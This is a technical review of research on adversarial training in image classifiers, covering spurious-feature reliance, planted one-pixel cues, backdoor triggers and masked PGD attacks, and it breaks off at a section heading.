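Some experiments suggest that ℓ∞ adversarial training makes a network rely mainly on a few pixels. Penalising the sum of absolute weights is a standard way to force most weights to zero, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that ℓ∞ adversarial training similarly produces sparse attribution maps. The paper proves this for one-layer networks and finds the same effect experimentally in deep networks trained on standard image datasets. Duan, Chen and colleagues, in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, also found that a few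 features dominate the predictions of networks trained this way.

Because of this concentration, random noise on a few important pixels, or a patch that covers them, can cause errors in a network that resists ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) changed the training method to spread the importance more evenly. This reduced the error rate by up to 60% under such noise and by up to 16.5% under occlusion, while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks. None of these three studies shows that the important pixels are spurious. They could equally belong to the object, and they could be scattered across the image instead of forming one mark.

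### Tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested their predictions on twenty robust networks trained on ImageNet. These were ResNet18s and ResNet50s trained using PGD with either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ limit, at five budgets each. The ℓ2 budgets ran from 0.25 to 5 and the ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. A standard network of each design served as the baseline.

Five benchmarks measured how much the networks relied on spurious features. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds contain objects pasted onto new backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took at home of household objects, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M identify the core parts of each image, so that experimenters can compare the effect of noise there with its effect elsewhere.

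| Benchmark | Comparison | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background from a random class instead of the same class | Larger accuracy drop than baseline in 9 of 10 | Larger drop in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Bird on the wrong background instead of the usual one | Larger drop in 10 of 10 | Larger drop in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or on the background | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
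| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core regions or elsewhere | Relatively less sensitive to core regions | No such decrease |
| ObjectNet | Photographs taken at home instead of ImageNet photographs | Larger relative drop | Larger relative drop |

The ℓ2 results agree well with the theory. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds also grew almost steadily with the training budget. Robust networks are less accurate overall, which complicates the comparison but would tend to shrink the gap, because they have less accuracy to lose. ResNet50 classified 75.8% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly after standard training but only 56.1% after ℓ2 training with a budget of 5. Replacing same-class backgrounds with backgrounds from random classes reduced that robust network's accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.

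A further check used ImageNet-C, which corrupts the whole image with noise, blur and similar effects and so leaves the link between object and background intact. Both robust and standard networks lost accuracy on ImageNet-C roughly in proportion to their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The extra loss on ObjectNet is therefore hard to attribute to a general weakness on unfamiliar images.

The ℓ∞ results are much less clear. On ImageNet-9, ℓ∞ training made the gap larger in only half the networks. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the scale of the spurious features. They think this scale is smaller in Salient ImageNet-1M, where a thousand classes share many kinds of background, than in RIVAL10, which has ten classes. This is plausible, but they did not measure the scale. In a follow-up with wider networks, ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features,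 which they acknowledge their theory does not explain.

Most of this evidence concerns backgrounds, which are large. The formula c√k gives a feature with many pixels a large scale under ℓ2 even if its contrast is low, so ℓ2 training might favour backgrounds. The same networks could respond differently to a small logo. The Waterbirds test is also limited because the team froze each network and trained a new final layer on images in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. The result therefore depends partly on how easily the new layer could extract the background from the network's existing features, not only on what the network relied on for its original task.

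### Newer evidence on backgrounds and shortcuts

In a larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet networks on nine measures of quality and compared eleven robust networks with their standard counterparts. One measure, object focus, tests how well accuracy holds up when an object appears on a background from another class. The standard networks averaged 0.94 and the robust ones 0.93, but the difference was not statistically significant.

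When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the adversarially trained networks relied on shape in 72% of decisions, compared with 29% for the standard networks. Adversarial training also lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%. These averages combine ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, so results under one norm could hide an increase in background reliance under the other. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that a robust network relies on backgrounds more than a standard one does.

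There is also evidence that spurious features can make a network more robust if they still match the correct class during the attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the higher the accuracy under attack on test images with the same tints. Accuracy rose by up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, which is large compared with usual ℓ∞ budgets, so an attacker could not easily remove it.

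*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar result for frequency shortcuts, which are fine or coarse repeating patterns that a network uses in place of an object's meaning. The network in that study that relied most on these shortcuts also had the best adversarial robustness. This is a correlation among a few networks with different designs, and the patterns need not be small or localised. But high robust accuracy on familiar test images is no evidence that a network has learned the core feature.

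*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) compares training on adversarial images with training on counterfactuals, which are images changed so that they plausibly show another class. Both kinds of image are labelled with the class that the change aims at, so this is not adversarial training in the usual sense. On Waterbirds, training on counterfactuals reduced reliance on spurious features much more than training on adversarial images did. It also raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by 12% compared with standard training.

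### When ℓ∞ attacks can reduce spurious reliance

In the regression model, the core features contain all the information about the answer. Real core features are often ambiguous, and a standard network may then also use a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed such a case, in which adversarial training can reduce the existing reliance on the spurious feature.

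The data have two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features. The core feature has an average of yμ₁, with Gaussian noise around it. The spurious feature has an average of yμ₂ in a proportion ζ of the examples and −yμ₂ in the rest. The spurious feature is useless if ζ is 0.5 and almost always agrees with the label if ζ is close to 1. Separability measures how easily a feature's two values can be told apart. For a one-dimensional feature with noise variance σ², it is m = μ²/σ².

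Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the classifier and the attack change together. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two stages:

1. They train a linear classifier on clean data and use its gradient to attack every training example in a single step.
2. They train a second linear classifier on the attacked examples, then test it on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

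They compare the two classifiers' accuracy on this balanced test. If the second is more accurate, training on the attacked data has reduced the harm from the spurious correlation.

ℓ2 attacks did not consistently improve accuracy. ℓ∞ attacks could improve it when the spurious correlation was moderate and the budget small, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Both kinds of attack could reduce accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

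A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ attack shifts both features by the same amount against the label, and the feature that loses the larger share of its average signal becomes less useful. If μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1.5 and the attack shifts each feature by 0.1, the core feature loses 10% of its signal. With ζ = 0.8, the spurious feature has an average signal of (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9 and loses 11% of it, so the second classifier should rely on this feature slightly less. With ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature's average signal is 1.35 and it loses only 7%, so reliance on it should rise.

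An ℓ2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the spurious feature sometimes points to the wrong class, the classifier gives it a low weight relative to its average signal. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's signal than of the core feature's, so adversarial training increases the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues checked the theory on artificial two-dimensional data. Both the two-stage method and adversarial training with a fresh attack at every step gave the predicted pattern. The researchers did not test images, because nobody has a good way to measure or control how separable a feature is in a photograph. The theoretical results also use a very small attack budget of 0.01, with feature averages between 0.5 and 3.

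The results are also hard to apply to marks because these calculations give every feature the same amount of noise, so a feature with a larger scale is also easier to separate. In an image, a feature with a small scale can still be easy to separate. A faint watermark, for example, may be perfectly consistent and easy to detect but have too little contrast to survive an ℓ∞ attack. If a bright mark appears in nearly every image of one class and the object itself is hard to recognise, both this analysis and the regression model suggest that adversarial training will increase reliance on the mark. If the mark is common but unreliable, or the object is easy to recognise, ℓ∞ training might reduce that reliance.

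### When the attack targets the core feature and data are scarce

Adversarial training can also move weight away from a core feature when there is no spurious correlation. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that contains information about the class. They found that training against such an attack can leave a classifier less robust to it than standard training would.

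The theorem concerns linear classifiers with d input coordinates and n training examples, where n is less than d − 1. The first coordinate is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining coordinates are noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, and by less than r/2, so its sign still gives the true class. A classifier that used only this coordinate would therefore have 100% robust accuracy.

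But with so few examples, a classifier can also separate the training data by chance differences in the noise. Training until it fits every example leads to the solution with the largest margin, which uses the signal and the noise in the proportions

(r − 2ε_train) : 2γ

Here ε_train is the attack budget during training, and γ is the margin that the noise coordinates achieve by themselves, typically about σ√((d − 1)/n). The attack moves the training examples of the two classes towards each other along the signal coordinate, which reduces the gap from r to r − 2ε_train. It does nothing to the chance differences, so the classifier relies more on those. Robust accuracy at a test budget of ε_test is

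Φ( (r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since γ does not depend on the training budget, robust accuracy always falls as ε_train rises.

The effect can be large. Suppose r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50, σ = 1, the test budget is 4, and γ has its typical value of about 4.5. Standard training then gives a robust accuracy of about 99.6%. Adversarial training with the same budget reduces the weight on the signal, relative to the noise, to a third of its value under standard training, and robust accuracy falls to about 81%. The classifier becomes less sensitive to changes in the signal, but it makes more mistakes because it uses the signal less.

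The theorem also holds for ℓ1 attacks with a budget below r/2, which here concentrate on the signal coordinate. A single decisive coordinate is the extreme case of a localised core feature, so the result is directly relevant to classifiers that should depend on a small region. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, weight moves to features that actually correlate with the answer, whereas here it moves to coincidences in a small training set.

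Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They built a version of Waterbirds whose random backgrounds did not predict the type of bird, and used networks pretrained on ImageNet. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and another applied motion blur only to the bird. Both attacks searched through a list of possible changes instead of following a gradient.

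With 20 training images, robust accuracy fell as the training budget increased under both attacks. Early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting, reduced the problem but did not remove it. With early stopping, robust accuracy under the brightness attack was 66.5% after adversarial training and 70.9% after standard training. In the 2022 version of the paper, adversarial training became the better choice at about 200 images for the brightness attack, while 50 images were enough for it to help against the blur attack.

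They also tested small occlusions on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could place a 2-by-2-pixel black square anywhere in the image. The training attack used the gradient to find promising positions and then tried each one. With 500 training images, 50 per class, a more thorough search during training made the final network less robust. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest attack available.

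Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 300 infrared images to distinguish a pointing index finger from an L-shaped hand. Adversarial training with black squares of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 pixels lowered robust accuracy. Because the classifier was linear, they could display its weights as a picture. The adversarially trained versions had visibly more weight on the background and other areas with no information about the gesture.

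Ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks did not produce this reversal. On small Waterbirds training sets, adversarial training against these attacks lowered clean accuracy but still raised robust accuracy. The standard networks misclassified every attacked image at an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, so adversarial training had much room to improve robust accuracy.

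## Experiments with planted cues

When a network misclassifies a bird on an unusual background, it is rarely clear which pixels caused the error. A planted cue removes most of this doubt. The experimenter adds a mark of known position, size and contrast to the training images of each class, then tests the network on images without the mark. If accuracy falls sharply, the network was relying on the mark.

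### One pixel per class

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) planted a one-pixel cue to protect people's photographs from being used to train networks without permission. They wanted to make "unlearnable examples", images that look normal but teach a network nothing useful. Their version changes one pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class, and leaves the test images unchanged.

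Choosing the pixel requires no network. For each class, the method tries all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. This gives 8,192 candidates. For each candidate and each image, let D be the difference between the original pixel and the new colour, added up over the three channels. The method picks the candidate with the highest

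score = (average of D over the class) / (variance of D over the class)

A high average means the new pixel stands out, and a low variance means it stands out by a similar amount in every image. For example, a black pixel would score well in a corner of the airplane photographs that usually shows pale sky.

A ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, quickly learned to classify the altered training images almost perfectly. On clean test images it was right only 15.56% of the time, compared with 94.01% after training on clean images and 10% for guessing. Five other designs, including two vision transformers, scored between 11% and 22%. Extra capacity did not help, as networks with 0.37 million to 146 million weights all scored between 14% and 22%. On a hundred ImageNet classes, where the cue was one pixel out of 50,176, the accuracy of three networks fell from 64–76% to about 10–11%. Guessing would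 give 1%, so these networks had learned a little about the pictures.

When Wu and colleagues picked a random pixel position and colour for each class, accuracy on clean images averaged 50.67% over ten runs. It was 46.22% when they kept the position but varied the colour, and 85.34% when they kept the colour fixed but varied the position. Networks evidently learn a consistent position more easily than a consistent colour.

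### What the networks had learned

Low accuracy on clean images could mean only that the pixels had disrupted training. To check this, Wu and colleagues took the change they had made to each training image, applied it to a different training image, and labelled the result with the first image's class. A network that classifies by the picture should match these labels about 10% of the time, and one that classifies by the pixel should match them much more often. A network trained on clean images matched 9.82% of the labels, and the network trained on cued images matched 72.43%.

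The test may understate how much the classifier relies on the pixel. In the paper's formula, the change is the target colour minus the original colour, so adding it to another image only approximates the target colour.

Accuracy on the original training images is more direct evidence. The network classified 99.97% of them correctly with the cue and 15.48% without it, although the two versions of each image differ in only one pixel.

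Wu and colleagues did not attack the finished networks, so their figures measure what the networks learned, not how often an attack succeeds. The figures do imply that restoring the original pixel overturns a correct prediction on at least 84% of the cued training images. An attacker with an ℓ0 limit of one pixel could therefore succeed on at least that share. The figures don't show whether PGD with a small ℓ∞ limit would succeed, because it cannot make such a large change to one pixel.

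### Why adversarial training leaves the pixel in place

Adversarial training works well against an older kind of unlearnable example, which adds error-minimising noise to the whole image. The noise changes each pixel by at most 8/255, and its designers optimised it so that a network can reach a low training loss by learning the noise alone. Wu and colleagues compared the two cues under many kinds of training. The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

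| Training method | Clean training images | One-pixel cue | Whole-image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial and Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 84.24 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 |
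| ℓ2 adversarial, 0.5 | 87.68 | 43.26 | 71.00 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 1 | 82.58 | 50.29 | 81.75 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 2 | 73.45 | 73.70 | 74.51 |

Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and RandAugment applies random distortions such as rotations and colour shifts. Both sometimes hide, move or recolour the planted pixel, which forces the network to learn other features. They are less effective against noise that covers the whole image.

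With ℓ∞ adversarial training, the pattern reverses because the noise and the planted pixel differ in contrast. The noise is no larger than the training attack's budget, so the attack can cancel it, and the network ends up as accurate as one adversarially trained on clean images. The pixel has an extreme value, and an attack limited to 8/255 can lower a colour channel only from 1 to 0.97, so the cue is never missing or much weaker during training.

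ℓ∞ training also seems to increase reliance on the pixel, as the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues predicts for a small, bright mark. The drop from 15.56% to 11.08% is weak evidence by itself, because both figures are close to guessing. The results with augmentation are more convincing. Adding adversarial training to Cutout costs 10 percentage points when the training images are clean but 37 when they contain the cue. With RandAugment, it costs 9 points and 26 points. Adversarial training thus undoes much of what the augmentations had achieved.

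Under ℓ2, the attack can concentrate its budget on the pixel. A colour pixel has three values, so replacing it completely takes an ℓ2 change of at most √3, or about 1.73. A budget of 2 is enough, and at that budget the network trained on cued images does as well as the one trained on clean images. But both are only about 73% accurate, so this remedy substantially reduces accuracy.

At smaller ℓ2 budgets, the size of the cue explains the results less well. Noise of 8/255 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, almost the same as the pixel's maximum. Yet with a budget of 1, adversarial training restores accuracy to 81.75% for the noise and only 50.29% for the pixel. Wu and colleagues say that adversarial training acts as global augmentation and so weakens mainly global cues, but this restates the result more than it explains it. The actual noise may also be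 shorter than the maximum of 1.74.

### The same contrast in backdoor triggers

A cue can also survive adversarial training if it appears in very few images. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to a small part of the training data so that the trigger later controls the network's prediction. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, put a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from one class. They added the same checkerboard to test images and counted how often the network predicted that class.

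The trigger worked every time, both after standard training and after ℓ∞ adversarial training at 12/255. The success rate of a second trigger, a faint picture blended over the whole image, fell from 98.47% to 4.56% after adversarial training at only 4/255. These rates measure the success of the triggers, not of PGD, but they show the same difference between a small, strong cue and a large, faint one.

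However, contrast does not explain everything here either. The checkerboard's success rate fell to nearly zero when the training budget rose to 16/255, which is still far too small to erase the checkerboard. Clean accuracy had dropped to about 70% by then. Gao and colleagues do not explain the sudden fall in success rate.

They found a remedy that lowers clean accuracy less: spatial adversarial training, where the attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. This distorts the checkerboard, and it reduced the trigger's success rate to 3.03% while clean accuracy stayed at 84.21%. Random shifts that lowered clean accuracy about as much left the success rate at 44.98%, so choosing the shifts adversarially mattered. Spatial training did not work well against the blended picture.

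### Removing the pixel before training

Later work has shown that the one-pixel cue is easy to remove by other means. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, used the fact that a single pixel is exactly the kind of feature a linear classifier finds first. Their method, orthogonal projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the cued images for a short time. Its weight vectors, one per class, come to resemble the planted pixels.
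2. Compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span those weight vectors.
3. Replace each image x by x − QQᵀx, which removes everything in the image that lies along those directions, and train the network on the result.

For CIFAR-10, this discards ten of the 3,072 dimensions. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 15.35% to 87.94%, close to the 90.16% that the same procedure gives when the training data is clean. Adversarial training at 8/255 failed again, with an accuracy of 11.77%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had expected this, because nothing limits how much the pixel's value can change.

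Combining the pixel with whole-image noise made the cue harder to counter. A defence then has to deal with both kinds of cue at once. Wu and colleagues had built such a dataset, CIFAR-10-S, on which projection reached only 39.43% and adversarial training 12.22%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on cued images learn only the cue. They took a network trained on the one-pixel data, kept all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 47.70%, compared with 35.97% when the earlier layers had random weights. The network had therefore learned some useful features, even though its original final layer made little use of them.

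More recent defences do at least as well. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has a few hundred or a few thousand images both with and without the cue. They train a generative model on these pairs to turn cued images back into the originals. With 500 to 4,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 12.01% to about 93–94%, practically the same as after training on clean data.

Two 2026 papers that propose new kinds of unlearnable example include the one-pixel method as a baseline. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy only from 25.32% to 27.33%. COIN, a defence that applies random transformations to the images, raised it to 79.09%, and orthogonal projection raised it to 86.48%. *FUSE* by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) reports accuracies between 79% and 89% under three defences.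 The pixel is therefore no longer much use for protecting data, but these results do not contradict the original finding about ℓ∞ adversarial training, because the successful defences remove or disrupt the cue instead of making small changes to its brightness.

### A short line compared with faint noise

The one-pixel cue appears in every training image, which is unusual for a real artefact. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues put cues in a random 30% of the images and compared a local cue with a global one. They trained networks to separate two classes at a time, with ten runs for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

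The local cue was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global cue was a faint mask of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, with a different mask for each class. One set of test images had the usual cues, a second had the cues swapped between the classes, and a third had no cues.

After ordinary training, both of the designs tested, ResNet-56 and VGG-11, were very accurate with the usual cues and did badly with the swapped ones, whether the cue was the line or the noise. A network can therefore learn a cue that is small, or one that is faint but covers the whole image.

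An attacker would see a large difference between the two cues. The table applies the earlier formulas to a linear classifier that gives equal weight to every value that differs between the two versions of its cue. The calculations assume pure red and blue and a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Cue | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pixel line | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.028 | 1.6 | 87 |

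An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is just enough to neutralise the noise but far too small to neutralise the line. Under ℓ1, the line is much easier to erase. Dagaev and colleagues ran no attacks, so nobody has checked these predictions on their networks.

The researchers wanted to stop networks from using the cues. They first trained a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, assuming it could learn only simple patterns. They then trained the full-size network, weighting each image by 1 − p, where p was the probability the tiny network gave to the image's correct class. Images that the tiny network classified correctly with high confidence, which were mostly the cued ones, therefore had little influence on the full-size network.

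The tiny network's weights alone identified which images had a cue with 91.53% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise. Weights from a full-size network were 70% accurate for both, which is no better than guessing that no image has a cue, since 70% of them did not. Training with the tiny network's weights made accuracy similarly high on all three test sets. The benefit was smaller for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the tiny network could learn some of the real differences.

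### Training against an attacker with a limited area

Down-weighting cued images may not work if a large share of the images contain the cue, as Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, point out. They instead placed a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier and trained it to make the classifier fail. The lens has two parts. One produces a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other produces a replacement image R. The classifier then receives

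I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

where I is the original image. Where A is 1 the lens replaces the pixel completely, and where A is 0 it leaves it alone. The classifier learns to lower its loss on I′ while the lens learns to raise it, as in adversarial training. But the limit applies to area:

penalty = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ

The lens can alter a fraction ρ of the image without penalty and is penalised for altering more. The penalty does not depend on how much each pixel changes. This is almost the opposite of an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed, and it suits attacks on small, bright features. In early versions, the classifier stopped using a cue once the lens had removed it, the lens then stopped removing it, and the cycle began again. Müller and colleagues reduced this problem by also showing the classifier the original images.

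The experiments tested the lens with a ResNet18 and four planted cues. On CIFAR-10, each image contained a dot whose colour or position indicated the class. The other task was to tell geese from pelicans in greyscale ImageNet photographs with either a logo or a text watermark across the whole image. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on clean images over three runs.

| Task and cue | Without lens | With lens |
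|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no cue | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10, colour of dot | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, position of dot | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| Goose or pelican, no cue | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| Goose or pelican, logo | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| Goose or pelican, watermark | 52.4 | 61.0 |

With the logo or the watermark, the ordinary classifier was hardly better than guessing between two classes. The lens recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for the watermark and most of it for the logo, although the logo result varied a lot between runs. One would expect a method that limits area to do worse on the watermark, which was the least localised cue. The lens also adapted to the type of cue, recolouring the dots when their colour indicated the class and painting them over with background when their position did.

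The main practical difficulty is choosing ρ. The best value for the dots was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that a dot covered. With a much larger value, the lens damaged so much of the image that accuracy on clean images fell. Someone who does not know the size of the cue has to guess ρ. The 75% baseline is also low for CIFAR-10, and the experiments included no comparison with PGD-based adversarial training, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to a stronger classifier.

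### Cue size and attack success

No published experiment appears to have measured how PGD's success rate changes with the size of a planted cue at a fixed contrast. Such an experiment would test the linear analysis, in which erasing a larger cue takes a larger ℓ2 budget but the same ℓ∞ budget. The BlockMNIST dataset pairs each digit with an uninformative block, so the location of the information is known, but researchers have mainly used it to test attribution maps.

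The closest result comes from Wu and colleagues, who planted one to four pixels per class. After standard training, accuracy on clean images was 15.56%, 15.24%, 9.74% and 9.71% for one, two, three and four pixels. With Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, the figures were 61.68%, 39.99%, 25.42% and 20.15%. Cutout was thus less effective against larger cues, perhaps because the square is less likely to cover all the pixels. These results concern how firmly a network learns a cue and do not show how large a change an attacker would need.

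### Inserted pixels that carry no information

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PGD in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, but the pixels they planted are the same in every image and so reveal nothing about the class. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant value between the original pixels. This raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, which they attribute to easier optimisation.

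They then attacked the enlarged images using 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, allowing changes to every pixel. Robust accuracy was 0.00%, compared with 0.07% for the network trained on ordinary images, a figure already so low that the inserted pixels could hardly have reduced it. When the team reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack but kept the changes to the original pixels, accuracy rose to 88.11%. The value of the constant made little difference.

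Bai and colleagues conclude that the loss is steep along the inserted pixels and that the attack concentrates almost entirely on them, but they do not report what share of the perturbation falls there. In the main experiment the images grew fivefold in each direction, so the inserted pixels made up 24 of every 25 and were not a small feature. The size of an ℓ∞ step does not depend on how steep the slope is, so about 96% of the change would land on the inserted pixels even if the network were no more sensitive to them than to the rest.

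The recovery after the reset is better evidence, since it shows that the changes to the original pixels did little damage alone. But it doesn't show that the original pixels are safe, because PGD chose those changes to work together with the changes to the inserted pixels and didn't account for the reset. An attacker who knew about the reset would optimise only the original pixels. Bai and colleagues did not try this, and say they aimed to study the shape of the loss, not to propose an unbeatable defence. The result also varies oddly with the attack. After ten steps of the Basic Iterative Method, the reset restored accuracy to only 60.02%, although a shorter attack should normally be weaker.

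The recovery also depends on the network's first layer, which moves across the image in steps of two pixels. When the images were enlarged by a factor of three, five, seven or nine, accuracy after PGD and the reset was between 81% and 88%. It was 0.01% with a factor of two and 12.67% with a factor of four, even though 15 of every 16 pixels are inserted at a factor of four. Bai and colleagues suggest that with even factors the first layer keeps lining up with the inserted grid at the same points, so the network learns less clearly that those pixels should be constant. With a factor of two, at least, the changes to the original pixels alone were enough to make the network misclassify almost every image.

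## Experiments that confine the attack to part of the image

To measure how vulnerable a region is, experimenters need an attack that stays inside the region from the first step, which the attack Bai and colleagues used did not do. Most experiments of this kind add a mask to an ordinary iterative attack.

### The masked update

A mask M has the same shape as the image. It contains a 1 for every value that the attack may change and a 0 for every other value. Masked PGD multiplies each step by the mask:

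xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack computes a new gradient at each step, so it can adapt to having fewer pixels to change. A random start needs the same mask, or the protected pixels will change before the first step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, setting the budget to zero at the protected pixels has the same effect, because projection then restores them after each step. Under ℓ2, the attacker should apply the mask before dividing the gradient by its length, because otherwise the protected pixels count towards that length and make the step on the remaining pixels smaller.

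Some experimenters draw the mask by hand, usually as a square in the middle of the image. Others use a box or outline around the object, or keep only the pixels that score highest on an attribution map.

For a linear classifier, the dual norms determine how much larger a perturbation must be when it is confined to part of the image. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε confined to a region lowers the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in that region. If all the weights have the same magnitude and the region contains a quarter of the pixels, the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large in ℓ∞ and twice as large in ℓ2 to match an unconfined attack. The required ℓ1 size stays the same, as long as the pixel values don't reach their limits. If the classifier uses only a small mark and the region covers it, confinement doesn't increase the required perturbation in any of these norms.

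### Central squares, frames and scattered pixels

*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) compared three hand-made masks on ImageNet photographs: a central square, a frame around the edge, and pixels scattered at random. The masks were equal in area and covered about 17%, 28% or 45% of the image. The attack took 250 steps of about 1/255 with no limit on the total change, so the useful measurement is how large a change each region needed.

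They used three networks and counted only adversarial examples that fooled both the attacked network and a second one. For attacks on ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG-16, the average ℓ2 change was 3.76 without a mask. With the smallest masks, it was 2.79 in the centre, 3.81 for random pixels and 4.32 in the frame. The change was smallest in the centre and largest in the frame for all six pairs of networks, probably because objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the middle, where a random mask includes some pixels and a frame includes none.

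The attack confined to the centre needed a smaller ℓ2 change than the unmasked attack, even though an unmasked attacker could choose the same central pixels. This is because the sign step moves every permitted pixel equally far, so an unmasked attack adds to the ℓ2 distance by changing pixels that hardly matter. The largest change to a single value rose from an average of 0.02 without a mask to 0.06 in the centre. The averages also leave out the attacks that stopped working. About 76% of the examples still fooled the second network after masking, and the rest may have been the harder images.

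### Single-step and iterative attacks under the same mask

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, applied central masks to FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for a change that causes an error while keeping the squared ℓ2 size of the change low. They tested the attacks on one network, Inception v3, using 50 ImageNet images from nine classes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

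| Share of pixels the attack may change | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | 100 | 82 |
| 75% | 72 | 100 | 88 |
| 50% | 60 | 84 | 82 |
| 25% | 22 | 36 | 72 |

Reddy and Gujral conclude that iterative attacks tolerate confinement better than FGSM. This is clearly true of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose success rate fell by only 10 percentage points. PGD's fell by 64 points and FGSM's by 54, so PGD did better only in relative terms, keeping 36% of its original success rate while FGSM kept 29%.

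The columns also measure different things. FGSM had a budget of 0.05 and counted as successful if it halved the network's confidence in its prediction. The other two attacks had to change the predicted class within 250 steps, and PGD had a budget of only 0.02. The Carlini-Wagner attack could make up for lost area by changing the remaining pixels more, which is enough to explain its advantage and has little to do with taking many steps.

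Confining the attacks also made them slower. With a quarter of the pixels, PGD needed about 24 times as many steps as it did without a mask, and Carlini-Wagner needed about seven times as many. The gap between PGD's largest upward and downward changes nearly quadrupled, although a step of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02 should let it no more than double. The attack may have exceeded its stated budget.

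### Masks taken from attribution maps

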